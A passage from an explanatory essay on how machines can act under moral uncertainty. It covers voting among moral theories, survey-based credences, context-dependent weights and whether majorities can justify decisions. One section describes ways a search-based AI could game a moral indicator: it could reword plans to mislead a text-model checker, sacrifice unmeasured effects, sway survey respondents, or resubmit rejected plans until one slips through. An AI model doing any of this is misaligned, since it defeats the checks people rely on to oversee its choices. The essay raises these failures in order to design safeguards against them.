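When theories have no common scale, a machine can hold a vote in which each theory counts in proportion to its credence. MacAskill and colleagues give the example of a judge who is confident that a defendant is innocent but expects a deadly riot if she acquits him. Her credences are divided among three theories:

| Credence | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
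| 35% | Convict | Order a retrial | Acquit |
| 34% | Order a retrial | Acquit | Convict |
| 31% | Acquit | Order a retrial | Convict |

If the judge follows the theory she finds most likely, she convicts an innocent man. The result of that rule also depends on how finely she divides her theories, because splitting the first into two slightly different versions, each with a credence of 17.5 per cent, would make the second the most likely. The Borda count, with her credences as votes, gives a retrial 134 points, an acquittal 96 and a conviction 70. A retrial seems a sensible choice, since it ranks first or second on every theory.

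Voting also has problems. Tarsney (2019), in *Normative uncertainty and social choice*, objects that the Borda count seems to turn rankings into numbers, as if the step from first to second place were always as large as the step from second to third. Gustafsson, in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, argues that methods which avoid comparing theories can recommend a series of choices that is worse, according to every theory, than the opposite choices. For example, suppose a machine gives three theories equal credence and considers three proposals in turn. Each proposal is good by 1 unit on two theories and bad by 3 units on the third, which is different each time. The machine accepts each proposal by two votes to one. On every theory the total is 1 + 1 − 3 = −1, so the machine should have refused all three. This problem matters more for machines than for people facing an occasional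 dilemma, because the same program may make thousands of linked decisions.

*Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (Ecoffet and Lehman, 2020) tests such methods on simulated agents that learn by trial and error to earn a reward. The simplest design uses a term in the objective, making the reward a credence-weighted sum of the theories' values. It has the same problem with units, since a theory measured in millionths of a unit would count a million times too much. Variance voting instead divides each theory's values by their standard deviation before weighting them, so that all theories have the same spread. If the standard deviation is calculated over all the situations that an agent meets, a theory still has more influence in situations where more is at stake by its own standards.

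Options that nobody would choose can change the result of variance voting. For example, suppose an agent can let a trolley harm five people or divert it so that it harms one. The two options are worth −5 and −1 on a utilitarian theory and 0 and −1 on a rule-based theory, and the credences are 0.6 and 0.4. After rescaling by standard deviation, the gap between the options is 2 on both theories. Weighted by credence, that gives 1.2 for diverting and 0.8 against, so the agent diverts the trolley. Suppose there is also an action that would cause a disaster, valued at −300 and −10. The utilitarian standard deviation rises to 140, which shrinks the gap between the first two options to 0.03, while the gap on the rule-based theory only falls to 0.22. The weighted figures are now about 0.02 for diverting and 0.09 against, so the agent lets the trolley hit the five people. Ecoffet and Lehman found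 this switch in many of their simulations. A designer could delete the disastrous option beforehand in this example, but Ecoffet and Lehman see no obvious way to do so in general.

### Estimating credences from choices

Martinho, Kroesen and Chorus (2021), in *Computer Says I Don't Know*, took both numbers in the formula from a survey. In 2017, 99 Dutch car commuters each judged 16 transport schemes. A scheme could raise or lower car tax by €300 a year, daily travel time by 20 minutes, serious injuries by 100 a year and road deaths by 5 a year. The researchers fitted a model that sorts respondents into groups and estimates how much weight each group gives to each effect. About 14 per cent cared only about lower tax, 65 per cent wanted improvements on every count, especially fewer injuries, and 22 per cent cared most about travel time. The researchers then used these shares as credences and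 each group's weights as a moral theory.

The three-group model's results hardly differed from those of a model with one set of weights for everybody. Both put the 16 schemes in the same order, and they chose differently in 85 of 5,000 random pairs, or 1.7 per cent. In one of these pairs, the model with one set of weights favoured a faster but deadlier scheme, while the three-group model favoured a safer but slower one. The gain from using three groups might be larger on a question that divides people more sharply than road schemes do.

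The credences here are also doubtful as measures of moral confidence. It is a stretch to call a wish for lower car tax a moral theory, and it is not 14 per cent likely to be true just because 14 per cent hold it. A standard statistical criterion favoured four or more groups, but the researchers chose three because more would be hard to interpret. The problem of units also remains, since the size of a group's weights depends partly on how consistently its members chose.

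Martinho and colleagues illustrate the method with AI systems that choose transport policy for a society. In November 2026, during a public argument over leaving decisions to AI, Anthropic's chief executive said that people should keep making governing decisions, with AI as an aid, and that automating a task such as driving is a separate matter (NDTV Profit, *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'*). On that distinction, an indicator might decide what a car does in a crash but should only advise on transport policy.

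### Optimising an indicator instead of consulting it

In the hospital example, the software chooses among patients already on a list. A more capable system can invent its own options and search through many of them for the highest score. This makes an indicator's errors much more dangerous, even if the indicator is as accurate as before.

Suppose an indicator rates 999 plans in 1,000 correctly and greatly overrates the remaining one. A system that compares two plans will encounter an overrated one about once in 500 decisions. A system that generates 1,000 plans has a 63 per cent chance of including at least one (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰), and with 10,000 plans it is practically certain to. When an overrated plan is included, the system will usually choose it, because it looks for the highest score. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes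 a target.

A search can exploit an indicator by finding wordings that mislead a text model. For example, an agent that describes its own plans to a model like Delphi could learn to add a phrase such as "if it creates jobs" without changing the plan. A search can also sacrifice whatever the survey left out. If respondents wanted shorter waiting lists, a system that manages a hospital could shorten them by making it harder for patients to join, since nobody asked about people who never get on a list. And if a system is scored on the next survey, it can do well by changing respondents' minds, as the chatbot did in the study by Teng and colleagues.

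An agent that acts over time may also affect which dilemmas arise. Ecoffet and Lehman tried a voting method that gives each moral theory a limited number of votes to use over a series of decisions. They wonder whether such an agent might learn to create situations in which a rival theory has a great deal at stake, so that the rival uses up its votes early, but they did not test this. Similarly, an agent that earns a high score for rescuing people has some reason to let emergencies develop.

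A system that only consults an indicator chooses a plan for other reasons and then checks it, so it meets the indicator's errors only as often as they occur among ordinary plans. It loses this advantage if it can revise a rejected plan and submit it again. Suppose the check passes a bad plan 1 time in 100. Over 100 attempts, the chance that at least one bad version passes is 63 per cent, and it is higher if the system learns from each rejection. If a human takes over after three failures, the chance is about 3 per cent. An indicator used as a limit therefore needs a maximum number of attempts as well as a threshold.

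Designers can check for over-optimisation by asking new respondents to judge decisions the system has made. If the indicator predicted 90 per cent approval and only 60 per cent of a new panel approve, the system has probably been selecting for the indicator's errors. The panel needs a full account of what happened, including effects the indicator does not measure. Designers must not train the system on the panel's answers, or the system may learn to mislead the panel too.

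## Letting the situation change the weights

Designers usually estimate moral weights from invented cases, long before a machine is used on real ones. A real case has details that no respondent considered, and some of them should change the decision. Context here means the facts of a situation that change which considerations matter or how far an indicator can be trusted. Computer scientists often use the word more broadly. Van Berkel, Tag and colleagues (2020), in *Human-Centred Artificial Intelligence*, adopt a definition that covers any information characterising the situation of a person, place or object, so the colour of a hospital's walls would be part of the context of a kidney allocation.

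Suppose a kidney exchange adds 0.3 to a patient's score for each dependant. Context can affect this calculation in three ways. If the patient's two children have grown up and earn their own living, the software should count no dependants instead of two. If the children are toddlers with no other parent, they should count for more than usual, so 0.3 is too low. If the hospital last updated the family's record ten years ago, the weight can stay at 0.3, but the score is less reliable, so the software should ask someone to check it. Lowering the weight because some records are old would reduce the score of every patient with dependants, including those whose records are up to date.

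A judgement can also vary with the state of the person making it. In a small survey by van Berkel and colleagues, 29 people said that context changes their moral values and 26 said that it does not. One participant said that a glass or two of wine made it easier to take decisions that would otherwise feel wrong. Drinking is a reason to trust someone's judgement less rather than to change a machine's weights. Another participant thought that values stay the same and only their expression varies. This fits the kidney example, since someone can care about children throughout and still give more weight to toddlers. Van Berkel and colleagues propose that AI systems look for the solution that best fits the user's current morality, within preset limits. Such a system would have to distinguish a change in the facts from a change in the user's mood.

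### When people may cut in line

The best evidence that the same consideration can count differently from case to case comes from *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2022), a study of judgements about cutting in line. Of 407 people recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, 301 passed an attention check. Each person imagined a line at a deli (12 cases), for a single bathroom (7) or at airport security (6). In one deli case, a customer eating soup has dropped his spoon, and participants said whether he may ask the cashier for a new one without waiting.

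Participants also rated, on a scale from −50 to +50, how much worse or better off cutting in line would leave the person doing it and the people at the front, middle and end of the line. They gave the same ratings for what would happen if everyone in that situation cut in. Half gave their verdicts first and half gave their ratings first, and the order made no detectable difference to the verdict in any of the 25 cases.

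The table gives the approximate share of people who approved in some of these cases. The group sizes add up to about 400, so they seem to include people who failed the attention check.

| Place | Reason for cutting in | Wants what the others are waiting for | Approve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deli | Is diabetic and urgently needs sugar | Yes | 89% |
| Deli | Dropped a spoon | No | 85% |
| Deli | Wants a refill of tap water | No | 56% |
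| Deli | Has questions about next week's catering order | No | 31% |
| Deli | Wants to order a sandwich | Yes | 21% |
| Bathroom | Is about to throw up | Yes | 86% |
| Bathroom | Needs to use the bathroom | Yes | 25% |
| Airport | Flight leaves in 20 minutes | Yes | 59% |
| Airport | Flight leaves in 3 hours | Yes | 19% |

One possible rule is that customers may cut in only if they don't want what the others are waiting for. Over all 12 deli cases, average approval was about 72 per cent for customers who met this condition and 52 per cent for those who did not. A fixed weight based on this difference would take 20 points from any customer who wanted to buy something. It would rank the diabetic below the customer with catering questions, although people approved of the diabetic nearly three times as often.

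A designer could add weights for urgency, delay and having already waited, but no fixed weight can represent a preference that reverses with the circumstances. Awad and colleagues give the example of someone who prefers red wine to white if the meal contains meat. If the same person prefers white with fish, any fixed weight for red is wrong for one of the two meals. Another of their examples is John, who never lets anyone cut in at the airport, but elsewhere lets people in if he isn't running late. A weighted sum can reproduce these answers by giving the airport a large penalty, but a strong enough reason would outweigh that penalty, whereas John makes no exceptions.

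Their own model has three layers. The facts of the case (the place and the reason for cutting in line) affect people's estimates of the consequences, and those estimates affect the verdict. The place can also affect the verdict directly, which represents people who apply a rule without thinking about consequences. In the simplest version, the software sorts each type of estimate into four bands and looks up what most people in the training data decided for each combination of place, reason and band. It then combines these decisions by vote to reach a verdict. The same estimate, such as that the last person in line would be slightly worse off, can therefore count in favour of cutting in to fetch a spoon and against cutting in to buy a soda.

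In a short paper with the same title, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2025) report that this version predicted 78.7 per cent of the verdicts held out of its training data. They describe their model as better than standard machine learning, but one standard method, XGBoost, also reached 78.7 per cent. Simpler guesses are a more informative comparison. Based on the published shares, always answering "acceptable" would be right about 58 per cent of the time, and giving the majority's answer for each case about 72 per cent. Knowing the place and the reason therefore improves accuracy by about 14 points, and each person's own estimates add about 7 more.

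The verdicts were most closely related to estimates of what would happen if everyone did the same, while the benefit to the person cutting in hardly mattered. The relation to these estimates was clear for a customer who wanted another soda but undetectable for one who had dropped a spoon. However, nearly everyone approved of fetching a spoon, which left little disagreement to explain. People also judged cutting in more strictly at the airport than at the deli or the bathroom. The place may not be the cause, because the reasons for cutting in differed too. For example, none of the airport cases involved a dropped spoon.

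### Finding the contexts in the data

Designers can also choose contexts by hand. The Moral Compass system, for example, has a default threshold for each field, but it applies the same threshold to every medical case. In *Morality is Contextual*, Morlat, Nahon and colleagues (2025) instead let people's judgements determine the contexts. They wrote 50 short cases for each of six actions, including euthanasia, stealing and lying to support someone, and asked 101 people whether to blame the person who acted, support them or stay neutral.

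For each action, the software takes the cases one at a time and compares each one's split of answers with those of the groups formed so far. A case joins the most similar group, or starts a new one if none is similar enough, and the software merges groups that have become nearly alike. A language model then lists the features that the cases in a group share, such as "late at night". Using a fitted weight for each feature, the software assigns a new case to a group and predicts the most common judgement.

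The predictions matched the majority's judgement in about 60 per cent of cases, compared with about 30 per cent for language models that received the cases directly. Random guessing among the three possible answers would be right a third of the time, so the comparison is stronger evidence that the prompted models did badly than that the new method does well. The majorities are uncertain, because only about 17 people judged each case.

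The method may also group cases that people judged alike for different reasons, such as a killing they excuse because of danger and one they excuse because of pity. The language model can get the facts of a case wrong too. In the main example, 59 per cent of respondents supported a farmer who shoots a stranger walking towards his barn late at night. The list of features includes "armed attacker", although the printed case mentions no weapon. A machine using that list would treat an unarmed visitor as a threat.

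General-purpose language models respond to context without this kind of training. According to *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026), adding details to a dilemma made nearly all the models tested more likely to break a moral rule, mostly by 5 to 15 percentage points. Details about consequences had the largest effect on average, followed by emotional and relationship details. Some of this shift may be correct, since people also make exceptions. To find out how much, a designer would need people's answers to the same dilemmas with and without the details.

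### The patient and the insulin

Szabo and Modgil (2025), in *Accounting for Context*, consider how far a machine can trust a moral theory's verdict in a particular case. They start from maximising expected choiceworthiness, using the share of people who support a theory as its credence. People express this support in simple invented cases where the consequences are given. In a real emergency, one theory's verdict may depend on facts that the machine cannot establish, while another's does not.

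In their example, a firefighting robot enters a burning hospital in a country under military blockade. It can deal with the fire in only one of two rooms. One contains an unconscious patient, who will die without help. The other contains a large store of insulin, and if the blockade continues, many diabetics may die without it. With little time and a small computer, the robot predicts that the blockade will continue, so on a utilitarian view it should save the insulin. A more thorough analysis would have shown that the blockade will probably end fairly soon. A rule that the robot must fight fires where someone is in immediate danger would lead it to help the patient, whether or not the blockade continues.

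Szabo and Modgil list four contextual factors that might change the weight a theory deserves:

- **Limited resources.** Following a rule takes little computation, but predicting consequences can take a great deal, and a hurried prediction is often wrong.
- **Uncertainty.** The less a machine knows about distant consequences, the less it can rely on a theory that depends on them. In the trolley problem, the five people on the track might be escaped murderers and the one a scientist close to a medical breakthrough.
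- **Novelty.** Rules can fail in situations that their authors did not foresee. A ban on vehicles in a park should not keep out an ambulance, and a robot forbidden to let anyone injure a human should not stop an emergency operation to open someone's airway.
- **Supererogation.** Some actions are good but more than duty requires. Suppose that survey respondents want a car in a tunnel to hit the wall, killing its passenger, to save three pedestrians. In a wider tunnel, the car could instead slide along the wall, with some risk to the passenger and to one pedestrian. Sacrificing the passenger may no longer be required.

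The tunnel example differs from the other three. The utilitarian theory is as reliable in the wide tunnel as in the narrow one, but the set of options has changed. The designer would do better to ask people about all three options than to trust the theory less.

To adjust the credences, Szabo and Modgil give each theory a reliability factor for each action, which is greater than 0 and at most 1. The adjusted credence in theory t for action x is

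c_x(t) = α × g(x, t) × c(t),

where c(t) is the original credence, g(x, t) is the reliability factor, and α is whatever number makes the credences for that action add up to 1. If several factors apply, they all multiply the credence.

Suppose that 60 per cent of people support utilitarianism and 40 per cent a rule-based theory. The utilitarian verdict on the insulin room depends on the doubtful forecast, so it gets a factor of 0.1, while the rule-based theory gets 1. Multiplying each theory's share by its factor gives 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 and 0.4 × 1 = 0.40. Dividing each by their sum, 0.46, gives adjusted credences of about 0.13 and 0.87. In the patient's room, both theories are fully reliable, so the credences stay at 0.6 and 0.4.

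Szabo and Modgil also consider a more cautious formula, which takes the smallest of the factors and the original credence instead of multiplying them. For the insulin room, this gives 0.1 and 0.4 before scaling and 0.2 and 0.8 after. With this formula, high reliability in one respect cannot make up for low reliability in another.

They then score the two actions. Saving the insulin is worth 1 on the utilitarian theory and 0 on the rule-based one, and saving the patient is worth 0 and 3. With the cautious formula, saving the insulin scores 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.2 and saving the patient scores 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 3 = 1.2, so the robot saves the patient. But the example does not show that the adjustment matters, because the robot would still save the patient with the original credences, which give scores of 0.6 for the insulin and 1.2 for the patient.

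The adjustment changes the choice if the rule-based theory values saving the patient at 1 instead of 3. Without it, the insulin room wins by 0.6 to 0.4. With the multiplying formula, the insulin room's score falls to 0.13, and the robot saves the patient. The choice reverses in the same way for any value of saving the patient between about 0.33 and 1.5. Outside that range the adjustment has no effect, because the insulin wins at lower values and the patient at higher ones with or without it.

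### When the option that every theory prefers loses

The adjustment can also violate the weak Pareto principle, which says that if every theory prefers one action to another, the combined ranking must too. Szabo and Modgil replace the rule-based theory with two-level utilitarianism, which follows useful rules where they exist and calculates consequences where they don't. This theory has a rule about saving lives that covers the patient, but no rule that covers the insulin. They also assume that the robot's computer is even weaker, so every verdict based on a calculation gets a factor of 0.1.

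| | Insulin room: value | Insulin room: adjusted credence | Patient's room: value | Patient's room: adjusted credence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary utilitarianism | 1 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.13 |
| Two-level utilitarianism | 4 | 0.40 | 3 | 0.87 |
| Total score | 2.2 | | 2.61 | |

Both theories assign a higher value to the insulin room, but the patient's room has the higher total. The credences for the insulin room stay the same because both theories are equally unreliable there, so the scaling cancels the two factors. In the patient's room, only two-level utilitarianism gives a reliable verdict, so its credence rises from 0.4 to 0.87. This raises the total because two-level utilitarianism also gives larger numbers than the other theory.

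Szabo and Modgil prove that the problem can arise whenever context can shift credences without restriction and some theory values the winning action more highly than some other theory values the losing one. They compare it with Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds in every group reverses in the combined data, and do not regard it as a fault in the method.

The standard illustration is graduate admission at the University of California, Berkeley, where men had a higher overall admission rate. In Szabo and Modgil's simplified account, every department admitted a larger share of women than of men. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an easy department admits 70 per cent of women and 60 per cent of men, and a hard one admits 20 and 10 per cent. If 90 of 100 women apply to the hard department and 90 of 100 men to the easy one, the university admits 25 women and 55 men. In the robot's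 case, the theories correspond to departments and the credences to the shares of applicants. The insulin room does better on each theory, but most of its weight is on the theory that gives low numbers.

The comparison with Berkeley explains the arithmetic but is a poor defence of the result. Someone who wants to know whether Berkeley's departments favoured men should look at each department, because the overall rate mixes the departments' decisions with the applicants' choices of where to apply. By the same reasoning, we should trust the theory-by-theory comparison, which favours the insulin.

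The reversal also depends on where each theory's scale starts. Normally, shifting all of a theory's values by the same amount makes no difference, because every action's total changes equally. But when the credences differ between actions, the totals can change by different amounts. If we subtract 3 from both of two-level utilitarianism's values, they become 1 for the insulin room and 0 for the patient's room, so the theory still prefers the insulin room by 1 point. The totals become 1.0 and 0, so the robot saves the insulin and the violation disappears. For the original totals to mean anything, each theory would need a natural zero, perhaps the value of doing nothing.

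### Where the doubt belongs, and who sets it

A slow computer is not evidence against utilitarianism. If the robot doubts its forecast, the utilitarian calculation already accounts for that doubt through the probability that the blockade will continue. In the version where the rule-based theory values the patient at 1, suppose the insulin is worth 1 if the blockade continues and nothing if it ends. A robot that thinks both equally likely should value the insulin room at 0.5 on the utilitarian theory. The insulin room's total is then 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, against 0.4 for the patient. The robot saves the patient without changing its credences, and would do so whenever the probability that the blockade continues is below two-thirds.

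This treatment also avoids violating the weak Pareto principle. A probability of one half reduces the insulin room's values from 1 and 4 to 0.5 and 2. Under two-level utilitarianism, the patient now scores 3 against 2 for the insulin, so the theories disagree. The totals are 1.1 for the insulin and 1.2 for the patient, so the robot saves the patient without overruling a unanimous preference.

Szabo and Modgil could reply that their credences measure public support, not the chance that a theory is true. Psychological research suggests that people may favour utilitarian reasoning when they know the consequences and rules when they don't. But if so, a designer should ask people about cases with uncertain consequences and measure how much their support changes. Novelty is harder to treat as a matter of probability. A ban on vehicles in a park does not fit the case of an ambulance, even if every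 forecast is correct, so giving the rule less weight may be sensible.

Another objection is that whoever chooses the factors can determine what the robot does. The figure of 0.1 is an illustration, not a measurement. In the version where the patient is worth 1, the robot saves the patient if the factor is below about 0.44 and the insulin if it is above. Given the same survey results, a robot would therefore save the insulin if its engineer chose 0.5 and the patient if its engineer chose 0.4.

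Szabo and Modgil prove that suitable factors can turn any set of credences into any other, as long as none is 0 or 1. For example, factors of 0.035 and 1 turn credences of 0.6 and 0.4 into 0.05 and 0.95. They present this as a step towards their result on the weak Pareto principle, but it also means that a survey doesn't constrain the outcome unless something limits the factors. A designer could base the factors on the machine's record of past forecasts, fix them before any emergency, and publish them. A cap on how far context can move a credence would also preserve some influence for survey respondents.

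Szabo and Modgil do not claim that their formulas describe how people adjust their views, or should adjust them. They suggest that conversation may work better than a formula, and give the example of an assistant that helps a user, Sally, choose between holidays in Malaga and Lanzarote. Sally prefers Malaga because of its smaller carbon footprint. The assistant reminds her that she has previously cared about value for money in hotels, which favours Lanzarote. She answers that hotels matter less this time because she will hardly be indoors. The objection about engineers mostly does not apply here, because the person whose values are at stake decides how context changes them. It still applies to a robot that acts for a whole society and has no time to ask.

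### Fusing models trained on different values

In *Contextual Value Alignment via Multilayer Combinatorial Fusion*, Wu, Bouneffouf and Hsu (2026) combine the answers of five copies of a language model, without using explicit credences. They trained each copy on examples for one of five values from moral psychology: authority, care, fairness, loyalty and sanctity. The examples came from a collection of questions with answers that people had revised.

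All five models answer each new question. A small language model splits their answers into single moral claims, and the software forms every possible pair. A classifier scores each pair on the five values, which gives five rankings. The software then combines the rankings in 104 ways, keeps the five results it measures as most different from the rest, and repeats the process for up to six rounds. Finally, the small model turns the top-ranked pair into an answer.

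Wu and colleagues measured how closely the answers resembled the human-revised ones, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The method scored 0.910 on 11,375 questions. The best single model, trained on loyalty, scored 0.866. Letting the five models debate for two rounds gave 0.870, and an earlier method that varies how it combines models with the context gave 0.875.

The researchers also replaced the ranking with a random choice of one pair of claims, and this still scored 0.883. More than a third of the gain over the best single model therefore comes from cutting the answers into short claims rather than from weighing values. The human answers were usually short, which would favour short outputs. The score measures resemblance to one reference answer, and no people judged whether the results were morally better, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge.

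In a second test, the researchers applied the fusion procedure to five general classifiers, none trained on a particular value, to predict whether people would call an action clearly wrong. The final accuracy was 92.2 per cent, against 89.7 per cent for the best single classifier. A simple average of three classifiers' scores in the first round had reached 93.3 per cent, but the researchers could identify that combination only by comparing the results.

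The method is contextual only in that different questions lead to different answers and rankings. It does not estimate which value matters most in a given situation. Some of the combinations give more weight to a value the more its scores differ from those of the other values, but the measure of difference ignores which pairs of claims get the high scores. Suppose that three pairs of claims score 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 on care, and 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 on authority. The software measures the difference between the two values as zero because both have the same three scores, even though they rank the pairs in opposite orders.

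## Whether counted opinions can justify a decision

Suppose two patients tie for a kidney, and the software gives it to patient A because 81 per cent of survey respondents preferred people like A. Patient B asks the hospital why. Written out in full, the hospital's argument is:

1. Of the people who took the survey, 81 per cent chose the patient who resembles A.
2. They chose the patient they thought should get the kidney, and other people would have chosen in much the same way.
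3. So most people think that A should get the kidney.
4. If most people think that an action is right, the software should do it.
5. So the software should give the kidney to A.

People who argue like this usually leave out line 4. Better samples and questions can strengthen the earlier lines, but no survey can support line 4, because it concerns what software ought to do. Even unanimous agreement in a poll would show only that people believe it.

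As it stands, line 4 is also false. Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane point out in *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies* (2021) that very many people, in some cases nearly everyone, once believed that women should be subordinate to men or that white people were superior. If a hospital in such a society had run a flawless survey of a million people on whether a husband may overrule his wife's refusal of an operation, it would probably have found a large majority for the husband, with a tiny margin of error.

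A defender of indicators therefore needs a weaker premise. The hospital could tell B that so many people are probably right, that someone had to settle the matter and everyone had an equal say, or that the public would not tolerate an exchange that ignored its views. Evidence for one of these replies gives little support to the others.

### Truth, fairness or a moral theory

Robinson (2023), in *Moral disagreement and artificial intelligence*, explains why it is hard to tell which reply fits. If Alice thinks the cinema is open and Bob thinks it is closed, a machine planning their evening should treat their opinions as evidence about a fact. If Carla wants to ski on holiday and Dan wants to snorkel, neither is mistaken, and the machine should look for a fair compromise. Now suppose Emma thinks that she and Fred must give their holiday money to charity, and Fred thinks that they need not. Both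 would enjoy the holiday but want to go only if it is morally permissible. Robinson assumes that one of them is wrong, as with the cinema, but a compromise also seems reasonable.

She calls methods that use opinions as evidence of moral truth "epistemic solutions" and methods that use them to reach a fair result "compromise solutions". Noothigattu's voting system is a compromise solution. A machine that turns people's disagreement into credences in moral theories uses an epistemic solution.

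Moral solutions largely ignore who disagrees with whom, and apply a principle. A designer could pick a moral theory, but it might be wrong. Designers could instead look for principles that everyone already accepts, perhaps human rights, or principles that people would accept if they did not know their own place in society. Robinson thinks that designers should use such agreement where they find it, but that it is limited. Even people who agree that a machine should judge actions by their consequences will disagree about which version of that view is right.

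### Majorities as evidence

The best argument for treating a majority as evidence is a theorem that the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. It applies when a group chooses between two options, one of which is correct. If every judge has the same better-than-even chance of being right, and the judgements are statistically independent, the majority's chance of being right increases with the size of the group and approaches certainty.

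For 101 judges who are each right 60 per cent of the time, the chance of a correct majority is

Σ C(101, k) × 0.6ᵏ × 0.4¹⁰¹⁻ᵏ, for k from 51 to 101,

where C(101, k) is the number of ways to pick k judges out of 101. The sum is about 98 per cent. On average 60.6 judges vote correctly, with a standard deviation of 4.9, so a wrong majority requires a result about two standard deviations below the average. If each judge is right only 40 per cent of the time, the majority is right about 2 per cent of the time, and the hospital would do far better to ask one judge at random.

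Nobody can tell which of these figures applies to a moral question, because there is no list of correct answers to check the judges against. Robinson suggests that if finding the right moral theory is like finding the right theory of physics, a vote may produce a "folk morality" as inaccurate as folk physics.

Independence is also doubtful, even if the judges vote in secret and never meet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that shared evidence, concepts and surroundings tend to make people right or wrong together. Suppose that what the judges share helps them on three questions in four, where each is right 70 per cent of the time, and misleads them on the rest, where each is right 30 per cent of the time. Each judge is then right 60 per cent of the time overall (0.75 × 0.7 + 0.25 × 0.3). But the majority of 101 such judges is right on only 75 per cent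 of questions, and adding more judges would not raise that figure, because the majority nearly always gets the misleading questions wrong.

Assuming that judges are independent leads to absurd confidence that the majority in a large survey is right, even when opinion is almost evenly split. If independent judges are each right 60 per cent of the time, every vote in a side's lead multiplies the odds that it is right by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. For someone who starts out undecided, a vote of 55 to 46 then gives odds of 1.5⁹, or about 38 to 1, that the majority is right. In a survey of a million people, a split of 50.1 to 49.9 per cent is a lead of 2,000 votes, which gives odds of 1.5²⁰⁰⁰ to 1, a number with 353 digits.

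A statistician can restore independence by looking only at cases in which the shared influences are the same. But in some of those cases the influences are misleading, and the judges are right less than half the time. The theorem requires both independence and competence, and the encyclopedia argues that real decisions almost never meet both conditions. The kidney respondents, for example, had no medical advice about cancer in remission. If most of them overestimated its danger, a survey a thousand times larger would have repeated the mistake.

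Agreement is better evidence when it comes from people who have little in common. Savulescu and colleagues therefore give extra weight to an intuition that people in many cultures share, unless someone can trace it to prejudice. In the Moral Machine experiment, participants from all three clusters of countries preferred to save more lives, so this preference is hard to explain as a local habit.

Even at its best, the theorem supports less than a kidney exchange needs. It assumes that a correct answer exists before anyone votes. That answer could be an eternal moral truth or something a society had already settled, but the vote itself cannot create it. The theorem also covers only choices between two options, so a majority could be right that heavy drinking should count against a patient while the fitted weight for drinking is the wrong size.

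### Majorities as a fair way to decide

A compromise can be fair even if its result is mistaken. When people have to act together but disagree in good faith, giving each an equal say avoids treating anyone's conscience as superior. The losers can think the decision wrong and still accept it, as they would an election result. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg (2021) add in *How AI Can Aid Bioethics* that the public pays for public hospitals, which gives it some right to have its values represented.

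Unlike survey respondents, voters in an election know that they are deciding something, can try to persuade one another, and can vote differently next time. The people who compared kidney patients were doing a short paid job, and B could reasonably ask why their answers should bind anyone. Savulescu and colleagues observe that in a democracy, an unpopular law can be legitimate if elected representatives passed it, and that popularity is only one reason in favour of a policy. A legislature that debated the survey and adopted its weights would therefore give B a better justification than the survey alone would.

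Some questions should not be put to a vote. Baum and Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, draw on the economist Amartya Sen, who argued that some matters belong to the individual. If someone thinks nudity is wrong and wants their phone to block nude pictures, the average view of all users is irrelevant. Baum and Slavkovik also see a case for leaving some decisions to people in particular roles, such as doctors. Rules that protect minorities reduce how often someone is outvoted, but they do not show that the matter should have been put to a vote.

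### What the public will accept

Awad and colleagues defend surveys about car crashes partly on practical grounds. They argue that even if ethicists agreed on how driverless cars should behave, their agreement would be useless if the public rejected it and refused to use the cars.

An invented example shows how powerful this argument can be. Suppose human drivers kill 1,000 people a year in some country. If everyone switched to driverless cars, 480 people a year would die under the rule that ethicists prefer and 500 under the rule that the public prefers. But only 20 per cent of drivers would switch under the ethicists' rule, against 80 per cent under the public's. The ethicists' rule leads to 0.2 × 480 + 0.8 × 1,000 = 896 deaths a year, and the public's to 0.8 × 500 + 0.2 × 1,000 = 600. The public's rule therefore saves 296 more lives a year, even though it would lead to more deaths if everyone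 switched.

This argument does not assume that the public is right, so it would also recommend giving in to a prejudice if enough people insisted on it. It also requires data on what people would refuse to live with. Asking them what is right does not reveal this, since people put up with taxes and speed limits that they would not have chosen.

People may also refuse what they say is right. Savulescu and colleagues cite an earlier survey by the Moral Machine researchers, in which 76 per cent of participants thought that cars should save the most lives. Participants rated their willingness to buy a car that protected them and their families at about 50 out of 100, and their willingness to buy one that would sacrifice them at 19. Savulescu and colleagues conclude that governments should step in rather than leave the choice to buyers. But participants also said that they would be less likely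 to buy a driverless car if the government required it to save the most lives. A designer who cares only about acceptance would have to ignore what most people think is right.

### Choosing the method with the least moral risk

Robinson finds that practical considerations do not decide between epistemic and compromise solutions, since an epistemic method can also count everyone's opinion equally, and no vote can guarantee that the losers will accept the result. She proposes choosing the method with the least moral risk, meaning the chance of getting things morally wrong and what would be lost by it. For example, an action that every plausible theory permits carries very little moral risk, while destroying the world in the hope that ending all suffering is the best possible act carries a huge amount.

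The risk depends heavily on the quality of the information. Robinson compares a system that infers people's healthcare preferences from their Amazon purchases with one that learns about a right to free healthcare from moral philosophers. The system that studies purchases may be much riskier, but it could be the less risky of the two if it had better information or the other system had worse.

In B's case, the least risky method might be to ignore the survey and hold a lottery between the tied patients. If the survey's weights are wrong, software that uses them penalises B for drinking, which some moral theories treat as a serious injustice, and does the same to similar patients in every tie. A lottery may give up some benefit, but few theories would condemn it.

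Moral risk is useful to compare, but people need moral views to estimate it. Someone who is nearly certain that only the satisfaction of preferences matters will see little danger in a machine that maximises it, while a sceptic will see a great deal. People can also disagree about how to settle moral disagreements. Robinson imagines a machine that is unsure whether a law requiring seatbelts is right, but sure that a compromise procedure such as a vote is the right way to decide. If people disagree about the procedure as well, the machine needs a further method for handling that disagreement, and so on. Its designers eventually have to adopt a method that not everyone accepts.

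### What people would think if they knew more

One response to mistaken majorities is to estimate what people would judge without their mistakes. Justice Thurgood Marshall of the US Supreme Court argued in this way about the death penalty. In a 1976 dissent in *Gregg v. Georgia*, Marshall restated a view from an earlier case: most Americans lacked the information they needed to judge its morality, and would consider it "shocking, unjust, and unacceptable" if they were better informed. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg generalise the idea and call their method Artificial Improved Democracy. It has seven steps:

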